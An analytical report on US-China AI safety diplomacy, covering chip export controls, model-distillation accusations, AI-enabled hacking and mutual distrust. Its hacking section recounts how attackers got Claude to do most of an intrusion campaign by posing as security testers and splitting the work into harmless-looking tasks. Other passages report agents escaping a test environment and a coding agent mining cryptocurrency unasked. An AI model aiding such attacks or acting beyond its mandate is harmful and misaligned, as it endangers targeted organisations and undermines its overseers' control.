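The separate bodies have so far not stopped the two governments from talking, since Trump and Xi agreed on their AI dialogue two months after the WAICO signing. WAICO serves a different purpose from the incident channel, and nothing in its agreement prevents China from sending warnings. The Trump administration objects to global rules but accepts narrow arrangements with Beijing alone. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen in November that he opposed global regulation of AI, but that he called for cooperation on "super intelligence" in his meeting with Xi, according to the Chinese account.

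The rival bodies add to suspicion. According to Tsinghua CISS, some people in American policy circles see WAICO as China's reply to Pax Silica. On the Chinese side, the columnist Chen Xia told Asia Times that Washington was using the bilateral talks to push through global rules that would put other nations at a permanent disadvantage. An official who believes either account will suspect a hidden motive in even a routine proposal, such as a common reporting form.

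The practical harm is likely to come later, if the two governments try to move from warnings to shared tests. By then CAISI may have spent years refining testing methods with its partners in the network, while WAICO's members settle on Chinese ones. Kenya could notice the difference early because it belongs to both groups. If a Chinese model gave dangerous advice in a Nairobi clinic, Kenyan officials might find that it had passed one set of tests and failed the other. They would also be in a good position to explain each side's tests to the other.

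Graylin advises the United States to engage with WAICO, for instance by sending observers and joining technical work on evaluation standards. He thinks China intends WAICO as a rival institution, but that its actual work complements the UN's. An American presence could lend weight to Chinese standards, including those on political content. Observers would not have to endorse anything, but an administration that voted against a UN panel of scientists is unlikely to send them to Shanghai. It could more easily ask for the same definition of an AI incident in its talks with Beijing and in the institute network, and Beijing could then take that definition to WAICO.

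## How do disputes over chips, copying and hacking affect the talks?

Chinese officials suspect that American talk of AI safety is a way to hold China back, and their main evidence is the American export controls on chips. Two newer disputes have added to this suspicion. American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models, and each government accuses the other of hacking. In September 2026 the American negotiators kept chips out of the AI talks. This probably made an agreement easier to reach, but it left them with little to offer in return for major concessions from China.

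### What the controls restrict

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for selling China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The rules set performance limits, and officials almost always refuse licences for the best chips. The rules also cover many foreign products that depend on American technology, so a factory in Taiwan cannot freely make such chips for a Chinese customer. The Dutch company ASML has been unable to sell China its most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, since 2019, and the limits have covered some less advanced machines since October 2023, Asia Times notes.

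Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips at once, so a shortage limits how large a model they can build and how many customers they can serve. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, one aim of the controls is to "choke off China's access to the future of AI". American officials usually stress military uses, while Chinese officials stress the economic damage. The same chips can train a model for planning air strikes or for running a shop, so the controls affect both military and commercial uses.

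The first chip controls had gaps. Chinese companies could link many weaker chips together, and manufacturers could get around a limit on how fast chips exchange data, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. In September 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a Chinese-made processor well beyond what the controls were meant to let Chinese factories produce. Washington responded to such workarounds with more rules, and Beijing treated each as a new provocation.

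### From a ban on the H20 to sales of the H200

On 2 December 2024, about two weeks after Biden and Xi made their statement in Lima on nuclear weapons, the Commerce Department added 140 companies and other bodies, most of them Chinese, to its trade blacklist. It also restricted sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. The next day, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and weapons.

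In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set worldwide licensing tiers for chips and controlled the weights of some advanced models. American companies and allied governments objected, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026.

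Policy on individual chips changed even faster. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to fall below the American limits, but in April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it anyway, which stopped sales. The administration reversed this decision in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal on Chinese magnets. Nvidia then agreed to give the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the much more powerful H200, with a 25 percent share for the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* points out that the policy gives China more high-end chips than it would otherwise have, and so a better chance of building frontier models.

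These reversals weakened the American argument that the controls are purely about security. In Geneva in 2024, American officials told China that the controls were not negotiable. Fourteen months later, their successors relaxed one of them as part of a deal over minerals.

### Rare earths and unwanted chips

China has its own export controls. In April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, it began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks, the controls led carmakers in several countries to stop some production lines.

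In October 2025 China announced wider rules, under which even foreign factories would need Chinese approval to export some products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Officials would have examined applications case by case if the materials were for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. With these rules China, like the United States, claimed authority over goods made in third countries. China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a research network funded by the Dutch government, writes that over the past decade export controls have grown from a tool of arms control into a way for great powers to keep economic advantages.

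After Trump and Xi met in Busan, the two governments traded suspensions of these controls. China suspended its October rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by companies already on it. Stanciuc reported that China's suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026, the same day as the tariff truce. The leaders have since extended the truce.

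Beijing also discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips that Washington allowed. In July 2025, about two weeks after the H20 decision, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had hidden functions that could track it or shut it down. Nvidia said the chip had none. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China. Customs officers reportedly held up H200s in January 2026, although Beijing later approved some purchases.

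The weak orders that Bessent described in November 2026 partly reflect Chinese policy, because Beijing wants companies to buy Chinese chips so that the domestic industry can grow. Companies that could rent better Nvidia chips abroad also had less reason to buy the H200.

If Beijing is reluctant to let companies buy the H200, an offer of more H200s is worth little to it in a bargain over safety. Access to chipmaking equipment would be worth far more because a factory can keep producing chips after relations get worse, which is also why Washington is least likely to offer it.

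### The November rule on rented chips

A developer in Beijing can train a model over the internet on chips in a Malaysian data centre. The older controls on shipments did not stop this because the chips never enter China. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Before the bill became law, the department restricted the sale of the chips, but not their rental.

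The rule that the department announced on 16 November 2026 requires sellers to get a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H200s. The same limit applies to companies from other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centres already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or risk restrictions on future purchases. Morrison Foerster explains that sellers also need licences to supply Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

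The department announced the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, and it took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. The timing may have had more to do with politics in Washington than with the trip. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported a week earlier that the rule could help the department answer its critics. One critic, Bessent, said the department had acted too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If Trump was right, the wish for good relations had already softened the controls, even though American negotiators treated chips as a separate subject.

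The rule also undermines that separation because of who wrote it. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it, described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent's department was therefore writing new chip restrictions while he prepared an AI dialogue with China. A Chinese official would find it hard to believe that the two were unrelated.

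Beijing objected within a day. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule economic coercion and said it ran counter to what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry accused Washington of departing from the two presidents' consensus and threatened unspecified countermeasures should it "insist on going its own way" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Xi still met Trump as planned two days later.

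The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another developer, Z.ai, had already missed its planned November release of its next flagship model. One of the sources said that the rule could push the release into 2027, and that American companies' efforts to stop copying had also contributed to the delay.

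### Who copied whom?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model millions of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the strong model shows its reasoning, the developer can train on those steps too. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

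OpenAI said in January 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June it attributed 28 million more to operators linked to Alibaba, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). Its September figures, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), were larger. These figures cover periods of different lengths, so the last column gives a daily average.

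| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

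The US government took up the companies' complaint in July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Fable 5 came out in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so any copied answers probably affected only the last stages of K3's training.

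On 8 September, 12 days before the New York talks, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said that they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies alleged that the companies reached American models through middlemen called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from, and through premium subscriptions shared by whole teams. They also alleged that MiniMax had tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into operating as if it were a MiniMax product.

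The advisory has weaknesses as evidence. It calls distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' work, but the number of exchanges does not show how much a model learned from them. It also says DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period, in August and September 2025, and long after the original R1. DeepSeek kept updating V3 that year, so the agencies may have combined several versions, but the public text does not support the claim as written.

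There is better evidence that distillation matters to at least some companies. Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent. If such safeguards then delayed Z.ai's flagship model, as The Business Times' source said, Z.ai must have been relying to some extent on answers from American models. Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in late November, which it says performs as well as models about three times its size.

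### How China answered

China's foreign ministry called the US advisory on distillation unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique and said that American companies had themselves distilled many Chinese models (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*).

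Alibaba did not respond when Global Times, a state newspaper, asked about Anthropic's June accusation. Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese company SenseTime, told the newspaper that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" after climbing it (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

The Chinese comparison is partly fair. American developers trained their models on huge amounts of text without asking the authors, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Fortune (2026) describes a debate over the line between wrongdoing and normal industry practice. But learning from an open-weight Chinese model is different from using fake accounts to access a closed American one. The Chinese developers published their weights for others to use, while Anthropic bars companies in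 China from using Claude.

In its statement, the commerce ministry also linked the dispute to the AI talks, saying China was willing to hold constructive discussions on the basis of equality but would take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. By late October the main public American response was still the advisory, which recommended defences but imposed no penalties. That restraint may have helped the September talks go ahead.

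Distillation could also make joint testing of models harder, if the two sides ever try it. A Chinese safety institute that wanted to check whether Claude helps with biological weapons would have to send it thousands of difficult questions and study its reasoning. This might look like distillation to Anthropic's monitoring software. The advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so the institute could get false results without knowing it. Joint testing would need approved accounts and an agreement on what the testers may keep, and Anthropic would have to trust that no answers reached a Chinese developer.

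### Hacking with AI

The hacking dispute is older than the AI talks. In 2023 and 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had got into the networks of American water, power and transport companies, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a future conflict. Beijing publicly denies the intrusions, but The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged them at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024 and linked them to American support for Taiwan.

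AI has made such operations easier. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to target about 30 companies and government agencies. The hackers chose the targets, told Claude that it was helping a security company test its defences, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The group succeeded in only a few cases, partly because Claude sometimes invented passwords that didn't work. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders could not easily check its attribution of the attack to the Chinese state.

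This use of AI has since become more common. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDEZ reported that in most of the operations it described, AI carried out or coordinated the attack instead of just answering questions. The users included criminals and state-backed hackers.

China makes similar accusations against the United States. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people they said worked for the National Security Agency (NSA) and accused them of attacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games. That October the Ministry of State Security said the NSA had spent years breaking into the centre in Xi'an that keeps China's official time. These cases affect how Beijing would read an American warning about an escaped AI agent, even though they did not centre on AI. The NSA was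 also one of the three agencies that signed the distillation advisory, which probably did not make the advisory more credible in China.

American officials have begun to describe Chinese models themselves as a danger. The day after Shenzhen, Bessent said that a lead for American labs was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. But anyone can run a model with open weights, so an attacker using a Chinese one is not necessarily Chinese. In the best-documented case of a Chinese state group using AI, the model was American. Its developer, Anthropic, could at least close the group's accounts, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off people who run it themselves. Beijing could discuss that problem without admitting to any hacking.

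Stanciuc, citing Nikkei, noted that before the September talks American officials planned to raise AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, and to ask AI companies in both countries to share information on threats. The published results mention neither subject. The request to the companies came at a bad time because Alibaba and Moonshot would have had to share information with competitors that had accused them of theft, less than two weeks after American security agencies publicly named them.

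A deal on hacking is possible, since the two countries have made one before. In September 2015, after the Obama administration threatened sanctions, Xi promised that China would not hack American companies to steal commercial secrets, and Obama made the same promise. Security companies saw fewer such attacks for a time, although the decline had begun before the deal. By 2018, American officials said that China had broken it.

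### Did keeping chips out help?

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer ruled out discussing AI chips and chipmaking equipment at the New York talks, although China had most consistently wanted to reopen those issues. China still attended, and its trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, called the talks "not bad". The two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel five days later.

There is a good case that the exclusion made this possible. Many members of Congress think the controls are too weak, and senators have proposed bills that would let Congress review licences for selling advanced chips to China. If Bessent had offered chips in return for a warning line, these critics might have attacked the dialogue as a concession. The Geneva meeting had also shown that talks about risk can turn into an argument about export controls.

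Before the talks, the columnist Chen Xia made the opposite argument, telling Asia Times that because the United States would not compromise on technology, the likely result was "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". The September texts came close to this prediction, with a channel that has no public procedure and a dialogue that probably missed its November date. But the missing session may have other causes, such as a month crowded with trade talks and difficulty finding the right officials.

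How much the exclusion matters depends on what Washington is asking for. A warning about an escaped agent helps the country that receives it and causes the sender some embarrassment, so the two sides can agree to exchange warnings. Under limits on open-weight models, however, Chinese companies would lose customers and influence abroad, while the leading American companies, which keep their best models closed, would lose very little. Beijing would want something in return, most obviously chips.

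Chips are also more closely tied to the AI talks than Greer suggested. The Trump administration relaxed its chip controls in 2025 to get Chinese minerals. Beijing could reasonably conclude that it can get looser controls by threatening to cut off rare earths, but not by cooperating on AI safety. As long as those threats work, it has little reason to make concessions on safety.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

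Supporters of the controls argue that an American lead makes AI safer. Suppose an American company finds during testing that its new model can help design a dangerous virus. If the company has a one-year lead over its nearest Chinese competitor, it can spend three months fixing the problem and keep most of that lead, but if its lead is only four months, the delay uses up most of it. The controls may also give Washington leverage, since China wants them lifted. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, published expert comments on the 2023 rules, which called keeping an edge in advanced chips "absolutely essential" for American leadership in AI.

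The argument about time holds only if someone uses the time for safety. Companies sometimes do, as Altman said of OpenAI. But no federal rule requires it, and Trump has cited the American lead as a reason not to add guardrails. A longer lead might just produce more powerful models sooner.

Similarly, export controls are useful in bargaining only if the other side believes it can get them lifted. Washington does not appear to have said which Chinese safety measures, if any, would lead it to relax them.

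Critics say the controls convince Beijing that American concern about safety is really an attempt at containment. In its reply on distillation, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of seeking "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly". The record supports only part of this criticism. Xi supported cooperation on AI safety in Shenzhen, as he had in 2023, despite new chip rules both times. The controls may have made Beijing less willing to accept specific limits, but it might have refused them anyway because it also wants to win the AI race.

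Rhodium Group, a research firm, described the October 2023 rules as a bet that Washington could keep tightening controls on China and manage the tension with "diplomatic guardrails". Three years later, this approach has partly worked. The two presidents meet often, and neither government has let a dispute over chips end the relationship. But the controls have also had side effects on safety. They gave Chinese developers a reason to distil American models, and a distilled model may learn the original's skills without learning to refuse dangerous requests. The new limits on renting may push Chinese developers towards domestic data centres, where outsiders can see less of what they are building.

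Trading chips for safety measures would not easily solve this. The United States could not take back delivered chips if a Chinese developer later stopped testing its models, and people outside the company might not notice that it had stopped. Washington could reduce that risk by approving chips in small batches and ending approvals if testing stopped, but it would still need a way to check that testing was continuing.

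## Why do analysts say there is almost no trust?

Analysts rarely use the exact words "almost no trust", but many have said something similar, some of them well before the 2026 talks. In June 2024, a month after the Geneva meeting, several warned that a lack of trust and the race for supremacy would make it hard for the two countries to regulate military AI together, according to the South China Morning Post's *Can US and China overcome mutual mistrust to agree rules*.

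Most of the recent statements about distrust date from the months before the September 2026 summit. In *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay from around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Xiao called "a profound deficit of trust" the obvious obstacle to cooperation. In mid-September, warnings appeared almost daily. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, made the strongest claim in an article titled *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). The next day, CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quoted analysts who said the race could drive humanity "off a cliff". The Economist published *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) on 20 September. One day after the New York talks, Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reported that experts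 saw room to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity.

After the Trump-Xi summit, analysts said more about what the two governments could do despite their distrust, but they did not suggest that the distrust had gone. Those in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) still thought substantial cooperation unlikely any time soon, but expected that modest steps might lead to closer diplomacy later. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said both governments wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI as a way to compete, which made "aggressive action together" very difficult. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argued that the two governments needed to make a habit of talking to each other.

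### What the distrust consists of

In these articles, "distrust" covers at least three beliefs: that the other side would cheat on an agreement, that it raises AI safety for selfish reasons, and that it would break its promises after a change of leader or mood. A government can hold one of these beliefs without the others. For example, Beijing might accept that Trump is sincerely worried about cyberattacks and still expect the next president to drop whatever Trump agrees to.

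The evidence that each side expects cheating comes mostly from outside AI agreements. The Heritage Foundation called it ironic that Beijing asked both countries to "honor our words" in May, given Chinese industrial espionage and the smuggling of American chips. It also noted that the United States had told its whole delegation to throw away anything they were given or bought in China. According to Xiao, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. These cases show that each country expects the other to spy. They are weaker evidence of whether either would break an AI agreement, because the two countries have made almost none. Neither government appears to have publicly accused the other of violating the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

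People can also expect the worst without much evidence. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* describes how, before ChatGPT, specialists believed rivals were putting AI in or near control of nuclear launches, even though AI was known to be unreliable at the time. The article calls this projecting the worst of a new technology onto the worst instincts of an adversary.

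There is better evidence that each side doubts the other's motives. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told DigiChina that Chinese officials at first regarded claims about the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. In September, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown in AI development, Chinese state media called the proposal a ploy to delay China, the Economist article reported. American officials allege that China sends spies to unofficial dialogues.

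Many also doubt that promises will last. David Rennie, a journalist at The Economist, spent a week talking to officials and scholars in Beijing in November 2025. In a post quoted by bedwards in *When Two American Analysts Lecture The Economist About China*, Rennie said they saw Trump's second term as an opportunity for China because he was not ideological and regarded Xi as a peer, but they also thought him unreliable. The Asia Society points to a more general problem, that the American officials in charge of such work change with the administration.

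### What the public surveys show

Opinion surveys in both countries show plenty of suspicion, though none of those below included a question about whether the other government would keep a promise about AI. The American figures come from Pew Research Center (2026), Axios' article on the same survey, *Americans grow a bit friendlier toward China* (2026), and Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. The Chinese figures come from *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, and China Focus' *Threat and Opportunity*.

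| Source | Who answered, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center and Axios | 3,507 American adults, March 2026 | 27% had a favourable view of China and 71% did not; 17% had confidence in Xi to do the right thing in world affairs |
| Change Research | American voters, April 2026 | A majority preferred stricter AI rules even at the risk of losing the lead |
| Kafura and colleagues | Chinese public, April to June 2025 | 17% saw the United States as a friend of China and 83% did not |
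| China Focus | 2,506 Chinese respondents, October 2025 to January 2026 | 73% saw the United States as a threat to China's security |

American opinion of China has improved slightly. In 2025, 21 percent of Americans viewed China favourably, and confidence in Xi has roughly doubled since 2023. Most Americans call China a competitor, and the share who call it an enemy has fallen since 2025. Americans also doubt their own government's handling of China, with 60 percent lacking confidence in Trump's approach.

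The Chinese answers are less hostile than the headline numbers suggest. China Focus found that respondents saw technological innovation as among the areas of both greatest threat and greatest shared interest. A majority in the survey by Kafura and colleagues wanted Beijing to combine cooperation with containment. Respondents in Tsinghua CISS's *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* thought the United States was trying to contain China but still supported economic cooperation with it. People in China may be careful about what they tell pollsters on these subjects, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

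These surveys do not suggest that public opinion forces either government to refuse cooperation. The Change Research result suggests that an American president could accept limits on AI without losing most voters. But officials conduct the negotiations, and there seems to be no comparable survey of those now serving. The closest is Kimmel's poll of 13 former officials and specialists, which asked about the prospects for different topics rather than about trust.

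### Is China racing to build human-level AI?

American policy often assumes that China is trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Werbach notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan is subtitled "Winning the Race". If the assumption is right, any pause by American companies could give China the lead. But if China mainly wants to use AI in its factories and hospitals, there may be more time than Washington thinks, and a Chinese official who shows little interest in talking about AGI may simply have other priorities.

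China's published plans are mostly about catching up and putting AI to use. The 2017 national plan aimed to match other countries' technology and applications by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and make China a global leader in AI by 2030, according to Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets that don't require AI that can do everything a person can. Under the plan, AI agents and smart devices should reach more than 70 percent use by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

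Several analysts therefore think that Washington has misread China, including Gregory Kulacki in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that the story of a race helps American companies that want government contracts or looser regulation. It quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who says that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

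The figures on investment and computing power point the same way. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) puts American private investment in AI at about 23 times China's, and The Economist puts China's computing power at about a seventh of America's. But neither figure settles whether China is racing. Private investment leaves out state money, which matters more in China, and China could be racing despite a shortage of computing power that is partly a result of American export controls.

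Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than the government's plans. The Economist judged them as focused as their American rivals on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that repeatedly improves itself "a very plain idea". The writer's impression is that these companies now take AGI seriously but have thought less about what would come after it.

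The Chinese state has also begun to discuss such systems, mainly as a danger. Xue Lan, who heads its expert committee on AI, said that models should not be allowed to keep improving themselves without people involved. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and it may represent the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

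Chinese companies are therefore racing towards AGI, while their government has mostly planned for something else. American policymakers have reason to worry about the companies whatever the government intends, because a private laboratory's model could be just as dangerous as a state one. But they have less reason to treat every Chinese statement on safety as cover for a secret state project. The Chinese government could still change course, particularly if it came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

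### Is dialogue a Chinese tactic?

Kimmel found that many American hawks think Beijing uses talks to gain time or concessions. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* does not go quite that far, but it gives the best argument for suspicion. The signatories of the 1922 naval treaty could measure the tonnage of each other's warships. AI has no equivalent, because a model's size is a poor guide to what it can do, and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks just like one that breaks it. Compliance would therefore hold a country back while a cheating rival got ahead.

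China's behaviour gives this view some support. According to The Economist, China has often asked the United States to ease its chip controls as a condition for discussing AI. Seth Center, who helped lead the American side in Geneva, says China's "heavily 'scripted' approach to diplomacy" does not work for a subject as new and fluid as AI. Officials limited to prepared positions will make slow progress even if nobody intends a delay.

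But R Street's argument is about agreements that limit AI development. An incident channel doesn't limit development, so China could not use it to hold back American companies while its own carried on. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) say talking also benefits the United States by giving Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

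A sceptic could object that China learns just as much about the United States, and that talks can soften American policy even if nobody signs anything. Trump himself suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed the November chip rule to avoid a row with Beijing, which supports the worry about softer policy, although Washington eventually issued the rule. R Street advises talking without signing anything, which seems reasonable for limits on development but too strict for an exchange of warnings.

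### Can rivals cooperate on a few things?

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told China Daily (2026) that the United States and China could compete vigorously and still take practical steps against shared risks, without broad trust or any compromise on national interests. Xiao takes a similar position and suggests that officials begin by addressing misuse by non-state groups. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants the two governments to set up a way to manage crises and define red lines, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

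The best argument for this position is that some cooperation already happens without negotiation. *MAD problem*, an Economist article from May 2026, reports that Baidu and other large Chinese developers have adopted open-source code from Anthropic that governs how AI agents communicate. It also suggests that the two countries may write AI rules in parallel, since their experts read many of the same technical papers. Neither requires a Chinese company to trust an American one, since Baidu's engineers, for example, can check the code themselves.

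Even a narrow subject can raise wider security problems. Suppose American officials find that an AI agent can break into a type of hospital software used in both countries. If they warn Beijing, Chinese hospitals can fix the flaw, but Chinese state hackers can also use it against American hospitals that have not yet done so. Xiao accepts that official talks need "a minimum level of mutual confidence" and asks governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington imposed such measures shortly before one in November.

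Supporters also disagree about how much to ask for. Chris McGuire, who worked in the Biden administration, wants an agreement that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American AI. MacCarthy and Schonander object that this would turn a technical exchange into an arms control negotiation. McGuire's version would achieve more if it worked, but R Street's argument about cheating also applies most strongly to it.

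In the hospital case, one possible response is to fix the flaw at home before telling the other side, as software companies often do before announcing a weakness. That would cause some delay but remove most of the danger. It would not close the "expertise-authority gap" that exists in both governments. The Asia Society warns that because of this gap, even a leader's approval may produce "a channel rather than a process".

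### Is American safety talk a form of containment?

Many Chinese scholars attribute the lack of trust at least partly to American rhetoric. A commentary for China-US Focus says that official American calls for "winning the AI race" turned questions of efficiency and innovation into matters of national power. It treats the resulting loss of trust as the most immediate constraint on cooperation. Jake Sullivan described the same distrust when he said that Chinese officials see American proposals for limits as a trap.

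People who warn about AI have given the Chinese some good reasons for suspicion. When Amodei called for a slowdown, he also advocated blocking sales of chipmaking equipment to China and cracking down on distillation and on Chinese access to foreign data centres. A slowdown on those terms would have kept American companies ahead and made it harder for Chinese ones to catch up. Bessent has been equally open about American aims. In May he said the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI safety measures and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal. Around the Fourth of July, he told a New York audience in *American Economic Statecraft in the 21st Century* that America would write the rules of the next economy.

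However, containment cannot explain why the warnings also restrict American companies. Amodei announced a slowdown in Anthropic's own development, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had also scaled back because competition did not "justify recklessness". Trump, who is most eager to stay ahead of China, rejected the slowdown. If safety were mainly a tool for holding China back, one would expect him to support the slowdown.

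The concern also seems to exist in China. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same risks. In September a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. Alibaba had disclosed a smaller incident in 2025, in which one of its coding agents began mining cryptocurrency without being asked. The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a column by Bloomberg's Catherine Thorbecke in Jewish World Review.

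Chinese critics can answer that a real danger can still be a convenient excuse. They may also rank the dangers differently. Another Thorbecke column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), argues that Beijing worries less about rogue agents than about people using AI to tear society apart. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that "hostile forces" were spreading political rumours with AI and that "certain countries" could mass-produce cyber weapons with American models. A government that sees the United States as the main source of AI danger will not readily accept American leadership on AI safety.

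The containment argument is right about some American proposals, such as export controls and calls for China to slow down while the United States leads. But a request for warnings about escaped agents doesn't fit that description, because the warnings would protect Chinese hospitals as well as American ones.

### Does China talk because America leads?

During the Beijing summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI, and that keeping this lead was "of utmost importance". He did not think there would be any talks if China were ahead. Analysts at Fudan University call this view "leadership enables dialogue". It suits the US administration, which wants to talk to China without looking weak at home.

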